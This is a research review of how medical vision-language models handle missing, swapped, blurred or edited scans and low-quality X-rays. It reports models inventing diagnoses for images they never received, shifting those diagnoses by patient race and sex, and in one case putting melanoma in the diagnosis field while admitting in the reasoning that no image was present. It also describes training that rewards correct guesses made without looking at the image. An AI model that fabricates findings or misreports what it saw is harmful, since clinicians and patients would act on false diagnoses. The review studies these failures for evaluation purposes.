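The PathMMU experiments with blank and swapped pictures also tested progressively stronger blur. Zhang and colleagues report that several models' accuracy stayed fairly stable even under strong blur. They take this as a sign that the models make little use of fine detail, but whether they are right depends on how each model scores with a blank or swapped picture.

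A steady SlideBench score under blur would not show whether SlideChat is robust, because seeing the sharp slides gained it only five correct answers. A drop would show that blurred slides mislead the model, but not that it had used the sharp ones. PathCLIP, for example, scored 21.8% on blurred lung tiles, far below the 78.2% it would have earned by calling every tile a tumor.

Counting changed answers would reveal more than comparing accuracy, with rewording the question as the baseline. Zhang and colleagues found that rewording a question changed 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, without measurably changing accuracy. If blurring the slide changes no more answers than rewording does, there is little sign that the blur affected the model's answers.

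Blur tests are most useful for models that clearly gain from the picture, such as Gemini-3-Pro, which gains 26.5 points on PathMMU. The tester can increase the blur until the gain disappears, then ask pathologists whether they could still read the tissue. For PathGen-LLaVA, the floor should be its score with the wrong tissue, about 57%, which leaves only 5 or 6 points for blur to remove.

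## Do models diagnose from blank, erased or swapped scans?

Several pathology models answered multiple-choice questions almost as well without the slide as with it. But multiple-choice questions force a model to guess, so these results don't show that it would invent a diagnosis if a hospital's software failed to attach the scan. Researchers have tested this more directly by withholding the scan, swapping it for another patient's, or erasing only the lesion. Models from late 2025 often described scans they never received. Nine newer models reported no findings on blank images but still reported about half of the erased lesions.

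### Describing a scan that isn't there

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions that come without images. The set has ten questions in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays to license plates. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" GPT-5 judged each reply and counted it as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed any doubt.

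On average, the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave such replies to more than 60% of the questions. The paper shows the rates for individual models only in a chart, but the University of Virginia's *mirage lesson plan*, a course page about the study, lists 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1.

Many of the replies were specific. Gemini 3 Pro described an acute stroke on the left side of a brain scan that didn't exist. GPT-5 wrote a full, normal report for a missing chest X-ray, which could be just as harmful if the patient were ill. When asked what tissue a missing slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

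Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a "final diagnosis" 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image to see which diseases it would invent. "Normal" was among the most common answers, and the model sometimes declined, but diseases together outnumbered both, including heart attacks and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The skew toward disease is less surprising because a request for a diagnosis already suggests that something is wrong.

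### Does the prompt cause the error?

The prompt in the diagnosis test also falsely stated "number of image attachments: 1", which may have led the model to answer as if it had an image. The main Phantom-0 test didn't include this line, though its questions still implied that there was an image.

The prompt's wording affects how often models produce mirages. When Asadi and colleagues told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Models noticed the missing image more often in ordinary chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces that developers use, but adding the false line about an attachment removed most of that advantage.

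Newer models did much better in a test with a different design. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) showed nine models a plain gray image and asked whether it contained a lesion. None reported a lesion, and all nine asked for a better image. The models' instructions explicitly allowed that reply, and a gray image is easier to notice than a missing one, so better models may not fully explain the improvement.

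The objection is therefore right that a rate of 60% or 90% doesn't tell us how often a patient using a chatbot would get an invented diagnosis. It is less convincing as a defense of the models, because software that sends scans automatically could produce the same false line by announcing an attachment and then failing to deliver it.

### A text-only model beats radiologists

Asadi and colleagues also ran ordinary benchmarks without the images. They defined the mirage score as a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. The score averaged 70% to 80% for four models on six benchmarks.

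This ratio doesn't subtract the points that a model could get by guessing. On a yes-or-no benchmark, a model that scores 70% with images and flips a coin without them has a mirage score of 71%. The actual accuracies are more informative, and for three of the benchmarks they follow from the published counts of correct answers:

| Model | MicroVQA, without / with | MedXpertQA-MM, without / with | MMMU-Pro, without / with |
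|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% / 61.5% | 43.9% / 65.5% | 47.9% / 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% / 63.5% | 49.2% / 65.9% | 49.6% / 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% / 68.8% | 37.9% / 77.8% | 44.6% / 81.0% |

MicroVQA covers microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM expert medical questions, both with five options. Without images, all three models scored well above the 20% expected from guessing, so the text reveals a lot about the answers. The paper also states that, on every benchmark, each model's accuracy without images was higher than its gain from adding them. These counts contradict that claim for Gemini 3 Pro, which gained 36.7 points from the images on MicroVQA and 39.9 on MedXpertQA-MM.

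Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On ReXVQA's private test questions, it beat every multimodal model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions before this training. It must have learned patterns in how the benchmark phrases its questions and options. The radiologists hadn't studied 100,000 examples of those patterns, so the result doesn't show who reads X-rays better. But a high score on ReXVQA can't establish that a model reads X-rays. A small driving model similarly learned to exploit the style of the answer options in Zoox's data.

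### What happens when the model knows it is guessing?

Benchmark designers often look for guessable questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when told the image was missing. On MMMU-Pro, its score was lower in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in five when it was told.

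They suggest that when the model assumes an image is present, it draws on hidden patterns that it ignores when openly guessing. That is possible, but the experiment tested only one model and changed only the prompt, which can affect scores for many reasons. Whatever the explanation, a test designer who tells the model that the image is missing will leave guessable questions in the test.

Their own filter, B-Clean, gives every question to each model in the comparison without the image and without saying that it is missing. It then removes any question that at least one model gets right. With the three models above, it removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75% in MMMU-Pro.

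Luck accounts for much of that. If the questions contained no clues and three models guessed independently among five options, at least one model would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions. With MMMU-Pro's four options, the figure would be 58%.

GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% on all of MicroVQA to 15.4%, below chance, on the 240 questions left after filtering. The lower score isn't a fair estimate of the model's ability to interpret images, because the filter removes easy questions along with guessable ones and keeps those whose wording suggests a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the filtered scores only to compare the models used in the filtering. Even among these models, the two ranking changes they found depend on gaps of one or two points between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 430 to 510 questions, which is within sampling error.

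### Diagnoses based on age, race and sex

*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) tested whether models that invent a diagnosis without a scan take it from the description of the patient. It reused the diagnosis prompt from *Mirage*, including the false line about an attachment, and added a sentence such as "I am a 65-year-old white man." The patients were 32 or 65 years old, male or female, and white, Black or "brown". Three models answered 100 times for each patient with each of three kinds of image.

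GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for every kind of patient. These are its most common ones, with the share of all replies that named them:

| Patient | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI | Skin mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | Pneumonia, 7% | Meningioma, 1% | Benign mole, 16% |
| White man, 32 | Collapsed lung, 54% | Multiple sclerosis, 70% | Benign mole, 47% |
| White woman, 32 | Sarcoidosis, 53% | Multiple sclerosis, 72% | Benign mole, 42% |
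| Black man, 32 | Sarcoidosis, 77% | Neurosarcoidosis, 34% | Benign mole, 43% |
| White man, 65 | COPD, 41% | Glioma, 63% | Melanoma, 40% |
| White woman, 65 | Hiatal hernia, 43% | Meningioma, 58% | Melanoma, 30% |
| Black woman, 65 | Sarcoidosis, 34% | Meningioma, 61% | Seborrheic keratosis, 47% |

Sarcoidosis is an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, and neurosarcoidosis is the same disease in the nervous system. COPD is a chronic lung disease. Gliomas and meningiomas are tumors in or around the brain, and a seborrheic keratosis is a harmless growth on the skin.

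Vohra's main measure compares responses to each patient description with responses to a prompt that has none. This mixes the effect of the patient's details with the effect of including any description, which made GPT-5.4 more likely to name a disease. Comparing the descriptions with each other is cleaner, and the differences are still large. Changing only the sex of a 65-year-old white patient changed the most common brain tumor diagnosis from glioma to meningioma.

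Claude Opus 4.7 usually refused, but it named melanoma in 94 of 100 replies to the 65-year-old white man with a mole. It also diagnosed sarcoidosis in 43% of replies to the young Black man and 13% of those to the young Black woman. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely named a disease for any patient.

Some of these patterns match real differences in disease rates, since melanoma is more common in older white men and sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans. Vohra therefore concludes that he can't tell from his data whether the patterns reflect bias or accurate knowledge of these rates. That seems too generous in Claude's melanoma case, because most moles on older white men are benign, even if the rates could justify more concern about them. Knowledge of the rates also can't explain why Claude refused every time the prompt didn't describe the patient.

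The melanoma result also depends on the prompt's wording. When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion", Claude refused all 100 times, so a test with only one wording could make it look either dangerous or safe. GPT-5.4's answers changed less. For a 65-year-old "brown" woman, it named seborrheic keratosis in 62% of replies about a mole and 65% of replies about a lesion.

The models had to reply in a fixed format with separate fields for the diagnosis and the reasoning. In 62 of its 94 melanoma replies, Claude acknowledged in the reasoning field that the image was missing but still entered melanoma as the diagnosis, although the format allowed it to leave that field empty. Hospital software that reads only the diagnosis field would record a melanoma in these cases, even though a person reading the reasoning would take the replies for refusals.

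### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

A model that invents findings without a scan might still rely on the scan when it has one. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* by keeping the questions fixed and changing the X-rays. They gave eight open systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most about whether a finding, such as fluid around the lung, is present.

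MedGemma-27B, which received only the text, answered 55.3% of questions correctly, more than two models that received the X-rays. But always answering "no" would score 52.0%. The text-only model answered "yes" to 93% of the questions about whether a finding was present, so it scored 91.8% on a group of 452 questions where the finding was always present. Across all questions about presence, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on present and absent findings, was 49.4%, no better than chance. The 55.3% also excludes questions it didn't answer, often because it output a request for the image instead. Counting those as errors lowers its score to 49.8%.

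Lotfinia and colleagues then took the questions about findings that each system had answered correctly and swapped in another patient's X-ray. In the same-label swap, the new patient has the same status for the finding, so the right answer stays the same. In the opposite-label swap, the right answer reverses. A perfect reader would change 0% of its answers after the same-label swap and 100% after the opposite-label swap:

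| System | Accuracy, original X-ray | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 72.2% | 17.7% | 59.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

RAD-DINO's accuracy covers only the 1,852 questions about findings, because the model can't answer the others, which ask whether a sentence from a report fits the X-ray.

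LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral changed its answers about equally often whether or not the swap reversed the correct answer, so the new image affected its answers but the finding in it did not. The first four systems changed their answers more often when the correct answer reversed, but even then they kept about half of them.

A system can keep its answer after a swap because it misreads the new X-ray, so these four did not necessarily ignore the X-ray half of the time. RAD-DINO, a set of simple classifiers that work from image features and never read a question, still kept 40.5% of its answers after the opposite-label swap. The difference between the two columns is another measure of accuracy, since it equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 100% on the swapped X-rays. Gemma's difference of about 31 points corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 65%.

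Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's rules out that an answer comes from the text alone. It doesn't show which part of the X-ray matters, because two patients differ in many ways. A sick patient may have tubes and wires on the chest, for example, and a model could use those instead of signs of the disease.

### Covering the evidence

For the 452 questions where a radiologist had drawn a box around the finding, Lotfinia and colleagues also covered the boxed area with a black rectangle. MedGemma-1.5 changed 33.5% of its correct answers, Gemma 29.8%, Qwen 17.5% and RAD-DINO 6.3%. To check whether any black patch would disturb the models, they covered an area of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirror-image position. This changed between 2.8% and 15.3% of correct answers.

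A low rate is not necessarily a bad sign, since RAD-DINO had the lowest rate and the best accuracy. Two radiologists who took the same test changed 38.4% and 13.3% of their correct answers, and on those cases the three VLMs that used the image had rates between theirs. Evidence for a disease often extends beyond the box. When two radiologists rated 120 of the boxes, one judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other only 47.

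The models' responses depended on what replaced the X-ray. When Gemma was given a photograph of a cat, it usually declined to answer, most often because there was "no chest". With no image, it declined every question about a finding, but Qwen still answered and kept 64% of its correct answers. With noise or a photograph, all three VLMs answered "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding, so their accuracy reflected only how often "no" was right.

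On 200 cases split evenly between present and absent findings, the two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, and the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. On another 80 cases, where the finding was always present, three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%, and LLaVA-Med scored 100% by saying "yes" every time.

### Erasing only the lesion

Gurram and colleagues made a more precise change. Software filled in the lesion with imitation tissue and left the rest of the image alone, so the setting that might suggest a disease remained. The test contains 219 images with a lesion and 288 without, from colonoscopy, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT. The nine commercial models are among the most recent in any published medical test. These are the results for five of them and for MedScope-4B, a small model that the researchers trained on images edited in the same way:

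| Model | Lesion images answered correctly | Erased lesions reported | Findings reported on lesion-free images | Evidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.0% | 48.4% | 16.7% | 0.402 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% | 0.342 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |
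| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 9.6% | 7.6% | 0.758 |

The models were almost equally accurate on images that showed a lesion, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the large differences in the next column.

The last column uses a control edit. The same software fills an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image and leaves the lesion intact. The evidence gap is

P(lesion denied | lesion erased) − P(lesion denied | control edit)

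where "denied" means that the model answered "absent" or referred the case to someone else. MedScope-4B denied 90.4% of the erased lesions and 14.6% of the intact ones after a control edit, which gives 0.904 − 0.146 = 0.758. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero. So does a model that answers "absent" whenever it notices signs of editing, because it would do that in both cases.

The models did not report lesions on the gray images, so the wording of the question alone cannot explain their reports on the erased images. Something in those images must have prompted the reports, perhaps the surrounding tissue or an instrument.

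The models could also have detected the lesion itself, if the software had not removed it completely. To check, Gurram and colleagues asked a radiologist and a gastroenterologist to read a sample without telling them which images were edited. Of 36 erased images, the specialists still saw the finding in 16. This seriously weakens the headline figures, because a model that reports a finding in those images may be right. But on the 20 images that the specialists accepted as free of the finding, the nine models reported it 43.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 56.1%). This is the best estimate in the study, though it relies on only 20 images and one specialist for each kind of image. More radiologists are still reading the sample.

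The models reported 27% of the lesions erased from colonoscopy images when asked about a polyp, and 52% when asked about any abnormality. A "yes" to the broader question may be correct if the image shows another problem.

### The same patient without editing

Gurram and colleagues also used unedited colonoscopy videos, since real patients don't have digitally erased lesions. From each video, they took one frame with a polyp and one without, and asked the same question about both. This rules out any effect of editing and compares each patient only with themselves.

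On 103 such pairs, the evidence gap was 0.466 for Gemini 4 Argon, 0.447 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.320 for GPT-6 Astra. These gaps are far below the ideal of 1, so editing alone doesn't explain the weakness. The models missed about a third of the polyps and didn't clearly rule out a polyp in 21% to 32% of the frames with no marked polyp. Some of those frames may show a real polyp, since the dataset marks only polyps that doctors removed.

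MedScope-4B lost its large advantage in this test, where its gap was 0.243, the same as before its special training. It also missed all 148 cases of pneumothorax (collapsed lung) on chest X-rays from sources outside its training data. It had learned not to report erased lesions but had not become better at finding real ones. Adding unedited images to the training raised the gap to 0.612 on videos from a new hospital. That was higher than the gaps for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and statistically indistinguishable from Gemini 4 Argon's 0.526.

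### How training can weaken the use of images

Part of the cause may be how developers reward their models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model answers practice questions, and training strengthens whatever produced a correct final answer, so a correct guess from the question's wording earns the same reward as a correct reading of the scan.

Earlier work had found that this kind of training on text-only medical questions could improve scores on image benchmarks as much as training with images. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked whether the models still used the images afterwards. They compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. The "swapped" column gives the accuracy with a random other image from the same benchmark:

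| Benchmark and training | Right image | Gray image | Swapped image | Answers changed by swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD, no extra training | 54% | 44% | 45% | 43% |
| VQA-RAD, text only | 63% | 51% | 49% | 42% |
| VQA-RAD, images and text | 63% | 44% | 46% | 29% |
| PMC-VQA, no extra training | 50% | 29% | 25% | 63% |
| PMC-VQA, text only | 44% | 30% | 25% | 65% |
| PMC-VQA, images and text | 57% | 48% | 44% | 55% |
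| All four, no extra training | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| All four, text only | 56.2% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| All four, images and text | 58.8% | 46.2% | 48.8% | 39.8% |

On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, text-only training raised accuracy by nine points, and seven of those points appeared even with a gray image. This fits the idea that the model had become better at answering without using the image. Over all four benchmarks, though, text-only training didn't raise accuracy, and the model changed its answers after an image swap slightly more often than it had before the training. Zafar and colleagues also stress that on PathVQA, a pathology set, the model scored 65% with swapped images and 56% with the right ones, but with 100 questions, that difference could easily be chance.

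The evidence is stronger for training with images. The model trained on PMC-VQA's images and questions gained seven points on that benchmark with the right image, but 19 points with a gray image and 19 with a swapped one, so most of what it learned evidently didn't depend on having the right image. SlideChat and DriveLM-Agent also learned to answer questions from their own training datasets without the images.

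A model can change fewer answers after an image swap without relying less on the image. On VQA-RAD, training with images cut the share of answers that changed after a swap from 43% to 29%, but the benefit of having the right image rose from 9 points to 17. The trained model may have stopped changing its answers at random.

Developers can reward models for declining to answer when the image is missing or wrong. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training that pairs each question with its proper image, a blank image, a wrong scan of the same kind and an unrelated picture. The model learns to answer only when it sees the proper image. Across ten base models, this lowered the rate of mirages on invalid images from 45–88% to 3–18%. Mirages on blank images disappeared, but the trained models also refused some questions about valid images. Most of the remaining errors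 involved wrong scans of the right kind. These may be impossible to eliminate by training on images alone, because another patient's chest X-ray can look like a suitable image for a question about fluid in the lungs.

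## Do poor X-rays lead to invented findings in reports?

A report generator drafts the description of an X-ray that a radiologist would otherwise write, such as "Heart size is normal. Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." A radiologist then checks and edits the draft. Unlike a yes-or-no question about a scan, which names a finding and can prompt a wrong answer through its wording alone, this task gives the model no hint about what to find. Developers train these VLMs on X-rays paired with past reports, many of them from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection.

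General-purpose VLMs often report nonexistent abnormalities on ordinary X-rays. Nobody has yet shown whether poor X-rays make them do so more often. The most direct study found no clear fall in clinical accuracy on low-quality X-rays, but its low-quality and better X-rays came from different patients.

### What counts as an invention?

Suppose an X-ray shows a small effusion (fluid around the lung) on the left. A report that adds a pneumothorax contains a hallucinated finding, and one that calls the chest normal contains an omission. A report of a "large right effusion" names the correct abnormality but gets its location and severity wrong.

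Papers differ in which errors they call hallucinations. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) counts omissions as hallucinations. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts only statements that a single frontal X-ray could never support, such as a comparison with an earlier scan. Under that definition, an invented pneumothorax is a false positive, not a hallucination.

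Most tests also count a finding as invented if the radiologist's report doesn't mention it, but the radiologist may have missed it. Lim and colleagues studied 478 emergency patients who had an X-ray and a CT scan on the same day. The radiologists' X-ray reports mentioned only 87 of the 202 effusions that CT showed. Many were probably too small to see on an X-ray, but a model that reports an effusion the radiologist left out may be right.

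### How software scores a report

Word-overlap scores can miss a reversed diagnosis. The draft "There is no left pleural effusion" contradicts the reference sentence "There is a small left pleural effusion", but they share five words in the same order, out of six and seven, so ROUGE-L is 2 × 5 / (6 + 7) = 0.77. The correct paraphrase "Fluid around the left lung" shares only "left" with the reference and scores 2 × 1 / (5 + 7) = 0.17.

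A labeler avoids this problem by turning each report into a list of findings. CheXbert, a language model trained for this purpose, checks a report for 14 observations, including effusion, pneumothorax and "no finding". The scoring program runs it on the draft and the reference and compares the two lists. Precision is the share of reported findings that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's findings that the draft reports. Inventions lower precision and omissions lower recall. F1 combines them:

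F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of correctly reported findings, FP the number of inventions and FN the number of omissions.

CheXbert would catch the reversed effusion, but its labels don't include side or size, so "large right effusion" and "small left effusion" get the same label. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to compare the reports in more detail. It splits both reports into single findings, matches those that describe the same thing, grades differences in features such as side, size and certainty, and rates how urgent each finding is. The main score is the number of clinically significant errors.

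When RadMatch's error counts were used to rank 200 chest X-ray reports, the ranking agreed with radiologists' rankings almost as closely as radiologists agreed with each other (0.79 compared with 0.81, where 1 means the same order). But RadMatch labels too many errors as significant. Radiologists who checked 100 errors with that label agreed on only 75.

### Two reports with the same F1

Suppose patient A's X-ray shows an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs (edema). Patient B's shows both of these and a pleural effusion.

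| | Draft report | Correct | Invented | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | Enlarged heart, edema, pneumothorax | 2 | 1 | 0 | 67% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Patient B | Enlarged heart, edema | 2 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 67% | 0.80 |

A large pneumothorax (collapsed lung) can kill quickly. If a doctor acts on patient A's draft, the patient could get an unnecessary chest tube. For patient B, the omission could delay drainage of the fluid or hide a sign of infection or cancer. The omission may change nothing if the effusion is small and doctors are already treating the patient for heart failure.

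The invented pneumothorax is easier to catch than the missing effusion, because a radiologist can check the X-ray for it, while nothing in patient B's draft points to the effusion. The omission may therefore be more dangerous if a busy radiologist approves the drafts, but the invention is more dangerous if software acts on them automatically. RadMatch's main score would be the same for both drafts because each has one significant error, although its detailed record would show the difference.

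Wang and Li found something similar when they combined six models and kept only the findings that enough of them mentioned. Requiring at least two models to mention a finding gave an F1 of 0.527, and requiring three gave 0.518. The stricter rule cut the share of absent findings that the combined models reported from 14.9% to 5.4%, but raised the share of real findings they missed from 30.0% to 53.0%.

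A model can also look safer than it is when a finding is rare. In the emergency study, MedGemma correctly reported no pneumothorax for 98.1% of the patients without one. But nine of the 11 patients for whom it reported a pneumothorax had none on CT, and it missed seven of the nine real cases. The labeler that extracted these findings may have made errors because MedGemma gave long lists of possibilities. MedGemma's median report had 275 words, compared with five for the radiologists.

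### Inventions on ordinary X-rays

In HalluCXR, published in May 2026, Wang and Li asked six models to describe each of 856 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, answer a yes-or-no question about one finding, and give a differential diagnosis (a list of diseases that could explain the image). The models produced 15,408 outputs, three per model for each X-ray.

The headline result is that 62% to 82% of each model's outputs contained a "hallucination", but this includes omissions. The 153 normal X-rays are a better measure of inventions, since they have no listed abnormality to miss:

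| Model | Outputs with an invention, normal X-rays | Inventions, all X-rays | Omissions, all X-rays | Average length of description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 7.6% | 1,794 | 2,836 | 128 characters |
| Qwen2-VL | 43.4% | 3,430 | 2,860 | 1,271 characters |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.0% | 4,039 | 1,303 | 2,084 characters |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 69.3% | 2,845 | 2,864 | 1,384 characters |
| InternVL2 | 70.8% | 4,309 | 2,618 | 1,609 characters |
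| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 6,143 | 1,061 | 1,229 characters |

BiomedCLIP only picks labels from a list, which limits the findings it can invent. The other five models write free text, and all of them often reported disease on normal X-rays.

These rates don't apply directly to reports, because two of the three prompts encourage inventions. One asks for a differential diagnosis, which encourages the model to name diseases even when there are none. The other is a yes-or-no question whose right answer for a normal X-ray was always "no", but Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT nearly always answered "yes". But these two prompts can't fully explain Gemini's rate. Even if all its answers to them contained an invention, at least two thirds of its plain descriptions of normal X-rays must have contained one too. The same calculation gives a minimum of 12% for InternVL2 and zero for GPT-5.1.

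The counts for all X-rays are less reliable. A separate run of Gemini counted the errors for every model except GPT-5.1, for which Wang and Li used keyword matching. The Gemini judge flagged errors in 34 of 38 outputs that human reviewers considered clean. The balance between invented and missed findings still differs a lot between models. Gemini 3 Flash invented far more findings than it missed, while BiomedCLIP did the opposite.

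Wang and Li propose using length as a warning sign because outputs with an error averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for clean ones. Across all outputs, length separated the two groups with an AUROC of 78%. Much of this separation comes from the prompts, because yes-or-no answers are short and less often wrong. Among plain descriptions, the AUROC was 64.5%. The suggested limit of 745 characters would also flag most descriptions by the five text-writing models. GPT-5.1 wrote the longest descriptions, but 87% of them had errors, compared with 96% of Gemini's.

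Models trained to write reports may omit findings more often than they invent them. *Automatic Fine-grained Segmentation-assisted Report Generation* (2025) describes two such models that missed findings about twice as often as they invented them (roughly 14% versus 6–7%). Their reports listed almost one fewer abnormality than the radiologists' reports.

Corbière and colleagues compared report generators with a fixed report that describes every patient as normal. On MIMIC-CXR, this template had 2.53 significant errors per report. The best of ten models had 2.08, and only three were clearly better than the template. Most CT models were worse than their templates because they added more false findings than real ones. One of them, Merlin, reported a hysterectomy in 84% of its test studies, and in 86% of the studies where the radiologist had described a prostate. Invented findings like this come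 from a language prior and can occur even when the image is good.

### Reports from low-quality X-rays

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Radiology Report Generation for Low-Quality X-Ray Images*, tested report generators on real X-rays of different quality. A Qwen VLM graded each X-ray as standard, mildly suboptimal or severely suboptimal, using the image, four automatic quality scores, a measure of exposure error from the file and a European guideline on image quality.

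This grader was tested on 100 pairs of X-rays in which a technician had repeated a poor image within 30 minutes. It rated the original no higher than the repeat in 99% of pairs. But ties counted as passes, so a grader that gave every image the same rating would score 100%.

These are the results for R2GenGPT, an existing report generator, before and after the researchers' new training:

| X-rays | ROUGE-L | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, new training |
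|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.288 | 0.337 | 0.254 | 0.275 | 0.277 |
| Mildly suboptimal | 0.260 | 0.353 | 0.288 | 0.291 | 0.321 |
| Severely suboptimal | 0.265 | 0.320 | 0.274 | 0.275 | 0.277 |

Precision, recall and F1 come from CheXbert. The listed F1 doesn't exactly match the F1 calculated from the listed precision and recall, probably because it is an average over findings or reports.

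The table only partly supports the consistent declines that Zhu and colleagues describe as image quality falls. ROUGE-L is lower on both suboptimal sets than on standard images, but slightly higher on the severe set than on the mild one. F1 is the same on the standard and severe sets and higher on the mild set.

The three sets contain different patients, so these results don't show that R2GenGPT is robust. The standard images came from fixed machines, while very sick patients often need a portable X-ray in bed. Tubes, wires or other devices appeared in 51% of the images that the grader rated mildly suboptimal and 63% of those rated severely suboptimal, so a model that always reported a device would have higher precision for that label on the worse images. Sicker patients could hide a real loss of accuracy in this way. They also have different reports, which could lower ROUGE-L even if the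 images were equally clear.

The new training tries to make the model learn the same things from good and poor images. At each step, it randomly divides the three quality levels into two groups, S and Q. The inner loop makes a trial update to the model's weights θ, using only S:

θ′ = θ − α·∇L(S; θ)

Here L is the model's error in predicting the reports, ∇L is its gradient, and α is the size of the step. The outer loop then measures the error of the trial weights on Q and adjusts the original weights to reduce it. For a small step, this error is approximately

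L(Q; θ) − α·∇L(Q; θ)·∇L(S; θ)

The product of the two gradients is positive when the update that helps on S also helps on Q. Training therefore favors features that are useful at every quality level, such as the shape of an effusion, over quirks of blurry images.

On mildly suboptimal images, the training raised F1 by 0.030 and precision from 0.353 to 0.411 (the figure in the paper's table; its text gives 0.461). Recall rose by only 0.010, so the main benefit seems to be fewer invented findings. The training helped least on severely suboptimal images, where F1 rose by 0.002, a negligible gain on a test of 514 images.

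### Does a poor image add inventions or omissions?

The precision and recall figures in the low-quality study don't show whether poor X-rays lead to invented findings. R2GenGPT's precision was slightly lower and its recall slightly higher on severely suboptimal images than on standard ones, which would be consistent with the model inventing more findings and missing fewer. A difference in the mix of patients could also produce this pattern.

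The closest evidence is Cheng and colleagues' normal-or-diseased test, which used the same chest X-rays with and without artifacts. With weak artifacts, the two Claude 3.5 Sonnet versions recognized more of the diseased X-rays, but their overall accuracy fell. Half of the X-rays were normal, so accuracy on those must have fallen by more than accuracy on the diseased ones rose. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models mistook artifacts for disease, since healthy lungs look dark on an X-ray and added haze can resemble an infection. On brain MRI and retinal scans, the models generally missed more disease.

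This is only weak evidence that poor X-rays lead to invented findings. Refusals counted as errors, so some of the lost accuracy on normal X-rays may come from refusals rather than false alarms. The models are also from 2024, and choosing between "normal" and "diseased" is much simpler than writing a report.

In *Diagnostic Accuracy of an Offline CNN Framework Utilizing Multi-View Chest X-Rays*, a specialist network's most common false alarms were for cloudy areas in the lung, often on poorly exposed images. The network most often missed pneumothorax, mainly small cases on front-to-back X-rays from portable machines. These examples don't show how much more often the errors happen on poor images than on good ones.

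Other tests of report generators don't separate the errors. *Revolutionizing Radiology Workflow with Factual and Efficient CXR Report Generation* (2025) tests a model under slight rotation, scaling and low noise, but measures robustness only by ROUGE-L.

It is still unknown whether poor X-rays lead models to invent findings in full reports. Zhu and colleagues' 100 pairs of repeated X-rays would be a good place to start, because each pair shows the same patient within half an hour. A model could write a report for each image, and radiologists could count the invented findings and omissions in each report. A hundred pairs would be too few for rare findings such as pneumothorax, but might be enough for common ones such as effusion.

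## Can models recognize an unusable image?

An X-ray too poor to read does little harm if the model recognizes the problem and requests a new one. Many models can detect heavy noise when asked about it but are much worse at detecting scan artifacts. Whether they then decline to answer depends on the prompt, the kind of image and even the order of the answer options.

### What people do with a poor image

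The radiographer who takes the images checks them before the patient leaves. If the patient moved or the X-ray missed part of the chest, the radiographer can reject the image and take another, which takes time and, for X-rays and CT, exposes the patient to more radiation. If a repeat isn't practical, the radiologist can report what is visible and state the limitation, as in "Lung bases not included. No pneumothorax in the visible lung."

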